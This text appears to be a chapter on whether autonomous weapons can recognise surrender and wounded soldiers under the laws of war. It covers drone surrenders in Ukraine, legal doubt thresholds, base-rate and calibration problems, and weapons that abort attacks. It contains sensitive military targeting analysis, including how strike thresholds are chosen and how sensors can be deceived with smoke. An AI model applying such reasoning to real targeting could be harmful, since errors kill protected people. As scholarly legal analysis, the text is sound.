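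Sparrow treats surrender as a combination of three intentions: to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to have the enemy perceive this, and to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. Philosophers call such an act *performative* because, under the right conditions, the signal itself changes the facts, as saying "I do" does at a wedding. A person who sincerely signals surrender immediately stops being a lawful target and becomes a protected person.

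The usual signals differ a good deal between land, sea and air.

| Who is surrendering | Usual signal | Difficulty for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Troops on foot | Laying down weapons and raising the hands | Someone taken by surprise may validly raise both hands while still carrying a weapon |
| Tank crew | Turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches, and climbing onto the tank or standing beside it | Crews also climb out because the tank is on fire |
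| Surface warship | Lowering the flag, or signalling with flags and lights | A missile guided only by radar cannot see a flag |
| Submarine | Calling on an underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag and the crew on deck | A torpedo that homes on sound cannot see the deck |
| Aircraft | None that states generally accept | The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes waggling the wings and opening the cockpit, but air forces have not made this a convention |

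States disagree about the meaning of even the best-known surrender signal, the white flag. Military manuals from Belgium, France and Cameroon treat it as a sign of surrender, and the ICRC includes it in its definition of surrender. American manuals say that it technically signals a wish to negotiate. Canada and Côte d'Ivoire teach that it does not necessarily mean surrender. Britain's manual says that the flag's only legal meaning is a request to communicate, but that in practice it has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during fighting.

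A weapon should not shoot the person carrying a white flag, whether it signals surrender or a request to talk, because the law also protects an authorised negotiator who comes forward with one. The flag's meaning matters for everyone else in the carrier's trench, who are protected if they are surrendering but not if they have only asked to talk. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers who went forward to accept their surrender were shot dead. According to an American military law handbook, the shots may have come from other Argentines who did not know about the flag. To respond correctly, a weapon would have to recognise the flag and determine whose surrender it signalled.

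Retreat can look like surrender, but an attacker may lawfully fire on retreating troops who throw away their rifles to run faster. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Department of Defense defended attacks on fleeing Iraqi forces on the grounds that a retreating force remains dangerous. A weapon that stopped whenever someone dropped a rifle would be legally safe, but an army might not accept it because it would spare many lawful targets.

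Surrender also continues after the first gesture. States generally require people who have surrendered to obey reasonable instructions, such as to kneel, stay still or come forward, and treat refusal as a sign that they have not really submitted. A captor can therefore test an ambiguous gesture by telling the person to step away from their rifle and watching what they do, which a weapon that only observes cannot do.

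### Feigned surrender

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means inviting the enemy to rely on a legal protection while intending to betray that trust. Its examples include pretending to surrender or to be disabled by wounds. The rule forbids playing dead in order to shoot a medic, but not playing dead only to be left alone.

No signal of surrender is conclusive, however well a machine detects it, because the surrender may be feigned as an act of perfidy. Sparrow notes that soldiers may sometimes lawfully attack people who appear to be surrendering, if they reasonably conclude that it is a trick. Judging whether a surrender is genuine is much harder than recognising the gesture. Suppose a group raises its hands, the weapon aborts its attack, and someone in the group fires at it. The weapon could probably register the shot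 as a hostile act. An hour later, the same people raise their hands again. Before attacking them, the weapon would have to establish that the first surrender was a pretence, rather than one man giving up while another kept shooting, and that they are pretending again.

If the weapon always stops attacking when enemy soldiers raise their hands, they can do so whenever it appears and start fighting again when it leaves. The weapon also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrender to a machine, with no troops nearby to collect them, would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. If this happened often, both armies might start to see every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be "disastrous".

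Sparrow rejects the view that nobody can surrender to a machine. On that view, surrender requires somebody to accept it, so a machine would not need to recognise the signal. Sparrow adds that if this were true, sending machines to hunt alone for long periods would leave the enemy no way to give up, much like an order to take no prisoners.

Infantry are quick to suspect a false surrender, in large part because believing one could get them killed. A machine has an advantage here. If an unmanned weapon holds fire for a false surrender, it risks only itself, unless it is protecting people nearby, so its owner can let it treat doubtful surrenders as real more often.

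### Wounds

A wound protects soldiers from attack only if they can no longer defend themselves, so a weapon that detects an injury must also estimate what the injured person could still do. It usually has to do this without any help from that person, who may be unconscious and unable to give the clear signal required of a soldier who surrenders.

The movements a camera can record are ambiguous:

- **Stillness.** The person may be unconscious, dead, asleep, playing dead or waiting in ambush. An infrared camera does not settle it, because an unconscious soldier and a hidden sniper are both warm, and a dead body takes hours to cool.
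- **Crawling.** A soldier with shattered legs crawls towards help. Armies also train healthy soldiers to crawl under fire.
- **Incoherent movement.** Concussion can make someone stagger or turn in circles. So can an attempt to keep a tree between oneself and a drone.
- **A hand moving to the chest.** The soldier may be pressing on a wound, or reaching for a tourniquet or a grenade.

Earlier events are often better evidence of a disabling wound than a person's posture. If a weapon's camera recorded an explosion throwing a man three metres, his stillness afterwards probably means that he is badly hurt. A second weapon arriving ten minutes later would record only a man lying in a field. Weapons could share their recordings if the radio link works and the software can establish that the recordings show the same man.

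Machines are getting better at finding injuries. Since 2023 the American research agency DARPA has run a Triage Challenge, in which teams use drones and ground robots to look for signs such as heavy bleeding and laboured breathing from a distance. The technology could help autonomous weapons avoid attacking wounded people, but a rescue robot has an easier task. It can approach casualties and ask them to respond, they have no reason to hide, and it does not have to determine whether a bleeding man could still throw a grenade. Drone footage of wounded soldiers is as poorly labelled as footage of suspected fighters, because it rarely comes with a record of what they could still do.

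### Does protection depend on who is attacking?

Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that an autonomous weapon could not tell whether someone is out of the fight even with perfect information about that person, because the answer depends on what each side can do to the other.

Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks in the 1991 Gulf War that meets a platoon of Iraqi infantry far from anyone else. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot harm the tanks, and, as far as the crews can tell, no radio. Umbrello and Wood think these soldiers are hors de combat, although they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered. If the tanks were escorting infantry, however, the same Iraqis could kill some of the escorted troops and so would no longer be hors de combat.

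The same reasoning applies to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, that passes over a company of fighters on its way to kill an insurgent leader. The fighters have no weapon that can reach it. Umbrello and Wood say these fighters are arguably hors de combat for the drone, but would be lawful targets if the drone were covering a team of Navy SEALs on the ground.

Umbrello and Wood base this on a sentence in the ICRC's 1987 commentary that describes a defenceless adversary as hors de combat "whether or not he has laid down arms". Armies routinely bomb people who cannot hit back, so they suggest reading "defenceless" as "powerless", meaning unable to harm the enemy at all.

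States do not accept anything this broad. They regard retreating troops as lawful targets because those troops may regroup, and an attacker does not normally have to offer a chance to surrender, however outmatched the enemy is. The wording of Article 41 also counts against it, because the article protects a person in the power of "an adverse Party", which is a whole side in the war. The fighters in the hills cannot hurt the Reaper, but they could ambush that side's soldiers the next day. A drone passing overhead with a few missiles also does not have a company of men in its power in any ordinary sense, since it cannot disarm or hold them.

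Umbrello and Wood acknowledge several of these difficulties. They have no direct answer to the case of a train carrying tanks and their crews far behind the front, which an enemy may lawfully bomb, but they reply that the law is already inconsistent because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. They also accept that reasonable people may disagree about the Iraqi platoon, and that their argument fails if the tank crews are uncertain whether the Iraqis can hurt anyone.

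The argument is more convincing when limited to the wounded, because Article 41 refers to the ability to defend oneself, which depends partly on the opponent. A man with shattered legs and a pistol can still kill a soldier who walks up to him, but he can do little to an armoured robot. If the robot is alone, it can also wait and watch for much longer than a frightened soldier could, so there are more wounds that it "should" recognise in the circumstances.

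This makes detection harder, because the weapon would have to detect whether friendly troops were approaching, as well as how badly the man with the pistol was hurt, to determine whether to spare him. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single test will work for every weapon or battle, and that commanders must be able to change a weapon's rules during an operation. For example, an army fighting its way into a city might treat nearly all enemy fighters as still in combat, but once it controls the streets, it might have to treat many more of them as being in its power. In 2021, Umbrello and Wood considered it technically implausible for a weapon to make such distinctions by itself.

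### Surrendering to drones in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones often enough since 2022 for Ukraine to organise the practice. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes a programme called "I Want to Live", under which a soldier can make an appointment by text, wait for a drone and follow it out with raised hands. Ukraine's armed forces also released video instructions. Lawyers were discussing the scheme by February 2023, in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). In the cases below, people controlled the machines remotely, so the cases are evidence of how humans recognise surrender through a camera, not of what software can do.

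Many soldiers surrender without arranging it in advance. A Ukrainian aerial scout told Kyiv Post that Russian soldiers raise a white flag, gesture or put up their hands, sometimes after a drone has dropped a note promising that they will be fed and not killed. The drone then descends and flies slowly ahead to show them the way. In another Kyiv Post article, the scout said the pilot can tilt the camera up and down for "yes" or turn it from side to side for "no".

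In 2023 a soldier named Anitin, alone in a trench under drone attack, signalled by hand that he wanted to surrender. According to DroneXL (2023), the pilots at first feared a trap, but his signals persuaded them that he meant it. One of them wrote "surrender follow the drone" in Russian on a ration packet and sent it to him on a small commercial drone. Anitin followed the drone across no man's land.

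Soldiers sometimes surrender to the drone sent to kill them. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a live camera, usually to crash an explosive into a target. In a case reported in Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone*, a soldier saw one approaching, threw away his weapon and gestured. The pilot held off attacking and led him out of a line of trees, and a second drone then took over watching him.

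Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine’s 31st Brigade* describes another crew ordered to attack two soldiers, one in a building and one in a basement. A strike killed the first man and wounded the second. On a later flight, the operators saw the wounded man signalling with his hands and guided him to Ukrainian positions. A weapon programmed to keep attacking until nothing in the basement moved would have killed him.

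Ukrainian special forces found a Russian soldier whose unit had abandoned him a month after he was wounded. They sent a drone with a bottle of water and a note. He put down his weapon and followed the drone, and thermal footage shows him walking with his hands up towards soldiers who come to meet him, Kyiv Post reported.

The pilots relied on more than the soldier's first gesture. They showed him where to go and watched whether he went. Walking into the open unarmed and following a drone towards the enemy is much harder to fake than raising one's hands, because it leaves the person exposed and away from his comrades. The drone guided and watched the soldier, and people then took him into custody. Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukrainian drone, video shows* describes a similar case, in which a drone led a man directly to a Ukrainian position, where soldiers detained him.

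Ground robots have since taken part in surrenders too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A drone lab on the front lines* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Ukrainians in the Kharkiv region used only robots and drones to capture Russian troops, for the first time in any war. DroneXL (2026), drawing on an essay by two US Army officers, describes an operation near Kharkiv in which soldiers surrendered to explosive drones and an explosive ground robot without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area of the fighting.

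Details of the larger operations are less certain. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in 2026 that unmanned systems alone had taken a Russian position and that its occupants had surrendered. 404 Media could not establish which battle he meant. The closest match was an assault in December 2025, but the press account mentioned no surrender, and the Ukrainian unit involved said it had found corpses in the position. In October 2026 Ukraine announced that an operation using remotely controlled ground robots had led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, describe a video of Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners and making them take a roll call, but could not verify it. Some of the prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed to their capture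 as much as the robots did.

Such encounters are likely to become more common. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* that Ukraine's ground robots carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026.

Nearly all the evidence about these surrenders comes from the army that took the prisoners, which has good reason to publish its successes and little reason to publish footage of a pilot who missed or ignored a raised hand. The cases show that people can recognise surrender through a drone's camera, but not how often they fail to.

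Recognising surrender does not guarantee that an attack will stop. In Iraq, the crew of an American Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that they "cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", and the crew killed them. The scholar Adam Roberts later called this advice "dogmatic and wrong". In Ukraine, Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that Russian forces appeared to have executed at least 15 Ukrainian soldiers who were trying to surrender, and that drones had filmed some of the incidents. A weapon that reliably detected surrender and was programmed to stop would have done better than the people in these cases.

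### Possible remedies

**Surrender beacons.** Sparrow considers giving every military unit a radio transmitter to broadcast an agreed surrender signal. A weapon could then detect surrender with just a receiver, without having to interpret gestures. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could carry a transmitter fairly easily. Equipping every infantry soldier is harder to imagine, and Sparrow calls it "wildly implausible" that insurgent groups would equip their members. Jamming could also block the signal, and a soldier's own commanders might forbid its use.

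A beacon could replace visual recognition only if states agreed that anyone without an active beacon remained a target. Soldiers whose beacon was lost or had a dead battery could not then surrender to a machine. If raised hands still counted as surrender, as they do under present law, the weapon would have to recognise those too. Beacons would therefore work better as an added protection than as a substitute for visual recognition.

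States could instead agree on one gesture that a camera can easily detect, such as holding both arms straight out to the sides and turning slowly. This would cost nothing, and Ukraine's instruction videos show that an army can teach the enemy a procedure during a war. The weapon could also flash a light in reply and require a second action, as the pilots do, such as walking to an open patch of ground. That would make false alarms less likely and faking surrender more dangerous. But soldiers who had never seen the instructions would use the old signals, which would still be valid.

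Someone who is unconscious cannot gesture or switch on a beacon. A beacon could switch itself on if its wearer stopped moving, but it would also protect soldiers who were asleep or lying in ambush, so armies would soon stop trusting it.

**Striking only equipment.** John Canning, an American naval weapons engineer, proposed that autonomous weapons should attack the enemy's weapons and leave people alone. He suggested destroying rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow replies that anything powerful enough to wreck an artillery piece or a tank's gun may kill its crew. So-called non-lethal weapons can also kill, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with them either.

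A weapon could be limited to attacking other unmanned systems, which would avoid most of the problem, but it would have to tell a robotic tank from a crewed one and would be far less useful. It could instead be allowed to attack only people who are firing, since they have plainly not surrendered. This would also protect anyone too badly hurt to shoot. But enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon came near, which they may lawfully do. Sparrow grants that a weapon that stops the enemy from firing just by circling overhead would be valuable, but it could not attack troops moving into position.

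**Asking a human before firing** is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, because people made the decision in every successful surrender described above. To be effective, though, the weapon has to request approval before every attack. If it does so only when it detects a possible surrender, no one will review the surrenders it fails to detect. Getting approval takes time and a working radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons largely for situations where they have neither. A weapon that always waits for permission is also no longer autonomous under the standard definition. People make mistakes too, as the Apache case shows, and someone looking at a blurred picture may be no better than the software at judging what a crawling man intends.

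Sparrow finds confining autonomous weapons to certain domains the most promising option. In combat between aircraft, there is no accepted way to surrender, so a weapon has almost nothing to recognise. Tanks, warships and surfaced submarines signal surrender in large, fairly standard ways that a machine might learn. The American CAPTOR mine released its torpedo only at submerged submarines, which were very unlikely to have surrendered.

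Confining a weapon to targets such as ships and vehicles also helps with wounds. The target of an attack on a warship is the ship, and a wounded sailor below deck does not make it immune, so the weapon need not assess anyone's injuries. Injuries do matter once the crew abandon ship or climb out of a burning tank. A weapon restricted to vehicles should then not attack the crew, provided it can detect that they have left the vehicle and does not treat people beside it as part of the target. The restriction helps least with infantry, and many of the small drones now in use are used against soldiers on foot.

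### How reliable would recognition have to be?

Sparrow offers three standards without choosing between them:

1. **The empirical standard.** The weapon recognises surrender about as often as soldiers actually do in war.
2. **The reasonable expectation standard.** It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered.
3. **Perfection.** It comes as close as possible to never attacking anyone who has surrendered.

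Suppose that of every 100 people who try to surrender, soldiers in the field recognise 85 and conscientious soldiers would recognise 95. A weapon that recognised 90 would meet the empirical standard and spare five more people than the soldiers it replaced, but it would kill five whom conscientious soldiers would have spared.

Sparrow expects those who judge the rules of war by their consequences to accept the empirical standard, because any improvement means fewer deaths. Those who think each surrendering soldier has a right to protection should demand at least the reasonable expectation standard, since sending a machine does not reduce what an army owes that person. The case for perfection is that people have limited senses and attention, while there is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine could do. Sparrow calls this more contentious but still arguable.

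The empirical standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how often human soldiers miss a surrender. Armies do not count these cases, and the people who could report them are usually dead. Engineers could test the reasonable expectation standard by showing careful observers the same footage as the machine, but this would leave out anything the observers might have learned by shouting an instruction. No finite test can prove perfection. Even to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misses fewer than 1 in 100 surrenders, engineers would need about 300 independent trials in a row without a miss, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

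## How much doubt should stop a strike?

A soldier can follow an order to hold fire in case of "substantial doubt" without putting a figure on it, but the match threshold in an autonomous weapon has to be a number. So someone must decide whether substantial doubt begins at 5, 20 or 40 per cent.

### What the law offers instead of a number

The rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian does not specify how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the delegates who drafted the Protocol debated this without settling it. Sari has collected the main answers since then.

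| Source | Standard | What a programmer could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" | A threshold close to certainty, but no figure |
| United Kingdom | Give the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | A limit on doubt, of unstated size |
| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful | A threshold just above 50 per cent |
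| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Presumably well above 50 per cent, but no figure |
| United States | An honest and genuine belief, held in good faith and based on more than speculation | Nothing directly, because it describes a person's state of mind |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The British standard also states that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

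Only Norway's standard, "more likely than not", translates directly into a threshold, and it is more permissive than it sounds. It may be a sensible minimum for a commander facing one hard decision. But if a weapon made 100 strikes, each with a 60 per cent chance that the target was lawful, about 40 would hit protected people or objects.

In 2015 the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law Experts Say* (2015) quotes the manual's reason, that a presumption might demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. The 2023 revision reversed this position, and attackers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*,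 Arthur van Coller reports that the lawyers Brian Cox and Geoffrey Corn criticise the manual for not stating how much certainty it takes to overcome the presumption. Cox points out that some doubt almost always exists, so an adviser who doesn't know how much doubt should stop an attack can give a commander little guidance.

Policies stricter than the law can be just as vague. In 2013, American policy on counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" both that the target was the right one and that no non-combatants would be hurt, but it did not define "near certainty" in figures either.

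### Certainty that varies with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for one threshold, and Sari agrees. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as an inequality:

```
value of the desired effect × chance of achieving it
    >  value of the unintended harm × chance of causing it
```

The chance that a strike achieves its intended effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon will destroy it, and whether destroying it will have the military result the attacker wants. The chance of unintended harm depends on whether the attacker has misidentified the target and whether the weapon will then hit it.

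Suppose an attacker believes that an insurgent commander is in a house, and that a strike is sure to kill whoever is there. If the attacker values killing the commander four times as much as avoiding the death of a civilian mistaken for one, the inequality permits the strike once the chance of a correct identification exceeds 20 per cent. If the target is a junior fighter, and the attacker values killing the fighter half as much as avoiding the civilian's death, the chance would have to exceed 67 per cent.

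The figure of 20 per cent shows the danger of using the inequality as a program, which would allow strikes that would probably kill the wrong person. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the inequality mechanically, say that nobody can express these values mathematically, and accept that speculation is never enough to justify an attack. They intend the inequality to guide commanders' thinking, but software could only apply it mechanically.

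The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, proposes a minimum level of certainty. In his view, an attacker must always reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, and the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls. He reasons that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports moral philosophy into the law. Whatever its legal merits, a fixed minimum would be useful in software, because it would stop a very high target value from pushing the threshold down to 20 per cent.

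Software that varied its threshold as Schmitt and Schauss suggest would need information about each target's value at that moment. For instance, disrupting a command post is worth less if the enemy has a backup, and a weapon's camera cannot show whether there is one. A commander could instead set a threshold for each type of target before launch, say 80 per cent for a rocket launcher and 95 per cent for a lorry. This would capture broad differences in value but not changes during the mission. If the enemy agreed to a local truce an hour after launch, the weapon would keep using thresholds chosen for a battle, though short missions reduce this problem.

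### How an accurate detector produces false strikes

Where lawful targets are rare, many of the people a detector flags will be protected, even if it is far more accurate than the signature of travelling at night in a group. Suppose a weapon observes 1,000 people, of whom 20 are lawful targets. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, so it flags 19 lawful targets and about 10 of the 980 protected people. If the weapon strikes everyone flagged, about a third of its strikes will be against protected people, even though the detector classified almost 99 per cent of people correctly.

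The same detector gives very different results in other places:

| Lawful targets per 1,000 people | Lawful targets flagged | Protected people flagged | Share of strikes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 84% |

If 20 in every 1,000 people are lawful targets, a person the detector flags has a 66 per cent chance of being one. That would satisfy Norway's standard, but it is hard to describe as reasonable certainty. To bring false strikes below 5 per cent of all strikes in this population, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 protected people, a tenth of its present rate.

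This calculation is quicker with odds. Before the detector flags anyone, the odds that a given person is a lawful target are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a lawful target as a protected person. Multiplying the two gives odds of 95 to 49, or a 66 per cent chance that a flagged person is a lawful target.

The starting odds have to come from outside the detector. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, observes that certainty about a target almost always rests on intelligence analysis, which lawyers rarely discuss unless something has gone wrong. Suppose analysts believe that 100 of the 1,000 people are fighters when the true number is 20. The weapon would start from odds of 1 to 9 and calculate that each person it flags has a 91 per cent chance of being a lawful target. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it would fire at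 everyone it flags, and a third of its strikes would be on people who are not lawful targets.

### When a gesture should stop an attack

The same method works for reasons to stop an attack. Suppose a weapon is tracking a man it has correctly identified as an enemy soldier, and there is a 1 per cent chance that he is surrendering. He then makes a gesture that is 20 times as likely if he is surrendering as if he is not. The odds that he is surrendering rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a chance of about 17 per cent.

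He is therefore still much more likely than not to be a lawful target. A weapon that applied Norway's wording would strike, while one programmed to abort whenever the chance of surrender exceeded 10 per cent would not. The Protocol does not settle which is right, because its rules on doubt concern civilians and civilian objects, and Article 41 protects a soldier whose surrender "should be recognized" but does not specify how probable the surrender must look.

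One way to choose the threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible errors. Let *C* be the cost of a false abort, *W* the cost of a false strike, and *s* the chance that the person is protected. Striking is wrong with probability *s*, so its expected cost is *s* × *W*. Aborting is wrong with probability 1 − *s*, so its expected cost is (1 − *s*) × *C*. The weapon should abort when striking has the higher expected cost:

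```
s × W > (1 − s) × C

which is the same as

s > C / (C + W)
```

If a false strike and a false abort are equally bad, the threshold for aborting is 50 per cent. If a false strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. For the soldier in the example, the weapon should abort if a false strike is more than about five times as bad as a false abort. This rule for when to stop is a simplified version of Schmitt and Schauss's inequality.

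Engineers can estimate how much more likely a surrendering person is to make a given gesture than someone who is not surrendering, although they have few recordings of real surrenders to work from. But they cannot measure how many enemy soldiers would have to escape to be as bad as killing one who was surrendering. A government would have to choose that ratio, perhaps by setting a range in its rules of engagement and letting commanders pick a figure within it for each mission. The ratio should depend on the situation, because wrongly halting an attack may only let a target escape when an unmanned weapon is hunting alone, but may get soldiers killed when the weapon is protecting a patrol under fire.

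The software will contain a threshold for how much doubt stops a strike, even if nobody openly chooses it. A developer who has the weapon strike whenever a person is more likely than not to be a lawful target has set that threshold at 50 per cent, and so has treated the death of a surrendering soldier as no worse than a missed target.

Those who hold that every surrendering soldier has a right to protection may reject any such ratio, but they must still accept some risk of a false strike if they allow any attack. At a ratio of 200 to 1, the threshold would be about 0.5 per cent. The chance that the soldier was surrendering was 1 per cent even before any gesture, so the weapon would already have had to abort.

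The calculation also leaves out a third option, waiting. Suppose the weapon circles and the soldier then walks into the open without a rifle, which is again 20 times as likely from someone who is surrendering. If the two signs are independent, the odds of surrender become 400 to 99, or about 80 per cent. Ukrainian drone pilots similarly gain certainty by watching whether a soldier follows the drone. A weapon that struck after the first sign, when the chance of surrender was 17 per cent, would have killed the soldier before the second appeared. However, a small attack drone two seconds from impact may not be able to wait.

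### Confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs

These calculations assume that the weapon's probabilities are accurate. Engineers call a system *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, gives the example that predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. If a weapon's matches at 0.95 are correct only 60 per cent of the time, a threshold of 95 per cent gives less protection than it seems to.

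A system that is well calibrated in testing can become poorly calibrated when conditions change. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, the part of a recognition system that turns an image into numbers a classifier can use to classify it. They used satellite and aerial images and added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severity levels. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share that were correct, and averaged the differences.

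On clear images, the systems were right 84 per cent of the time on average, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, which covered the whole image, accuracy fell to 15 per cent. More seriously, confidence did not fall with accuracy. The gap between them grew to between 32 and 82 points, depending on the encoder, and almost every system was overconfident. Motion blur had a much smaller effect.

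Standard remedies did not solve the problem. Rescaling all confidence scores by a single factor, chosen using clear images, left the gap almost unchanged under moderate cloud. Averaging several classifiers helped somewhat but took more computation. Another kind of classifier roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also let the systems give no answer on the tenth of images with the lowest confidence scores. This improved accuracy on clear images, but the benefit disappeared as conditions worsened, because many errors had high confidence scores.

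The cloud was artificial and none of the systems was a weapon, so the exact figures would not apply to weapons in real cloud. But the problem also appears in other tests. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that the calibration error of DETR, a widely used detector, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, though it changed less for some simpler detectors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that engineers who tune thresholds once, on familiar data, have no guarantee of how many objects the detector will miss in new conditions.

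A weapon may also meet a kind of object that was not in its training data, and a classifier forced to choose among the kinds it knows will misidentify it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The networks had learned most types from images at the test angle, but a few types only from other angles. Accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent at the largest difference in angle, compared with 22 per cent when every type lacked images at the test angle. The networks assigned most images of those few types to the types they knew from that angle. A weapon with a good library of enemy vehicles and a poor one of civilian lorries could similarly mistake a lorry for an enemy vehicle.

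Low confidence is an unreliable warning that an object is unfamiliar. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues trained classifiers on two types of ship and tested them on a third. They scored how well different signals separated the unfamiliar ships from the familiar ones, with 100 for perfect separation and 50 for chance. When tankers were the unfamiliar type in one dataset, the best score for confidence was 42.5, so the classifiers tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar ships. An image's distance from the training examples was a far better signal, with a best score of 87.9. In the other dataset, the same measure scored only 48 for tankers, no better than guessing.

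Newer methods improve calibration somewhat. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to make the confidence of three-dimensional object detectors more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, by accounting for how densely the training data covers similar inputs. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method whose calibration error stayed lower than that of most alternatives as images became more distorted. But better calibration does not give a weapon's sensors a clearer view. In thick smoke, a well-calibrated weapon would correctly assign low confidence to its identifications, and someone would still have to decide what it should do then.

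### Whether to strike or hold fire when unsure

For attacks on people, and on objects that could be civilian, the law favours holding fire. Sari argues that a weapon that does not engage when its confidence in a match is below a set level applies the presumption of civilian status, because it does not treat the person or object as a military objective. The weapon can do this without experiencing doubt, but its owners must show that a reasonable commander would accept the level they chose.

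The British qualification about protecting troops reflects the risk a soldier takes by waiting, so it has little force for an unmanned weapon with nobody to protect.

Defence against missiles is the main exception. Firing by default makes sense for Phalanx only because hardly anything except a missile flies fast and low towards a ship. The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, which shows the danger of firing by default where civilian aircraft also fly.

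A rule to hold fire when confidence is low would not prevent errors made with high confidence, however. The weapon would also need a test for unfamiliar inputs, such as a measure of their distance from its training examples, and fixed limits on the conditions in which it may attack. The ship study showed that such a test can fail without warning, so preventing these errors would depend heavily on limits on where the weapon may attack and in how much darkness or smoke.

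Surrender needs yet another default, because a weapon that holds fire when it has low confidence that an object is a howitzer will strike when it has low confidence that a soldier is surrendering. If smoke hides a soldier's hands but not their body heat, the weapon could identify the soldier as a target with high confidence and fail to detect the surrender.

To avoid this, the weapon must treat "no sign of surrender" as evidence against surrender only if its sensors could have detected a sign. Suppose that in a clear view it detects 90 per cent of surrenders. If the chance of surrender was 1 per cent and the weapon detects no sign of it, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent. In smoke, where it would detect none, the chance stays at 1 per cent. A weapon set to abort above 0.5 per cent could therefore attack in the clear view but not in the smoke.

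Enemy soldiers could exploit this by making smoke or covering themselves with sheets whenever a weapon appeared. This would be lawful, just as hiding from a human gunner is. The attacker would then have more false aborts, and if most missions ended that way, commanders would have a strong reason to raise the abort threshold. The weapon would then strike more often but be no better at detecting surrender.

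## Can a weapon be built to call off its own attack?

Simple versions of such weapons have existed for more than a century. A 1907 treaty on naval warfare banned torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target, and anchored mines that stayed live after breaking loose. The ICRC cites the treaty as an early precedent for regulating autonomous weapons.

Some modern weapons can also abort when they lose a signal or fail to recognise a building. These events are easy for sensors to detect, but they rarely coincide with the legal grounds for stopping an attack.

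### What makes existing weapons stop

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on air-defence radars, breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting, and can then resume searching. It steers by the radar's signal, so it would probably miss without it. The loss of signal does not indicate whether the radar is still a lawful target.

| What happens during the dive | Effect on the lawfulness of the strike | What the Harpy does |
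|---|---|---|
| The crew switches off the radar to hide | None | Breaks off |
| The radar's generator fails | None | Breaks off |
| A bus full of civilians stops beside the radar | The expected harm may now be excessive | Keeps diving |
| The attacker's own troops capture the radar and leave it running | The radar is no longer an enemy military objective | Keeps diving |

Later versions of the American HARM missile, which also homes in on radars, instead store the radar's position and keep flying towards it if they lose the signal. Both responses can be lawful, since a silent radar is normally still a military objective. The designs differ for tactical reasons, because a loitering munition can wait for the radar to come back on and a fast missile cannot.

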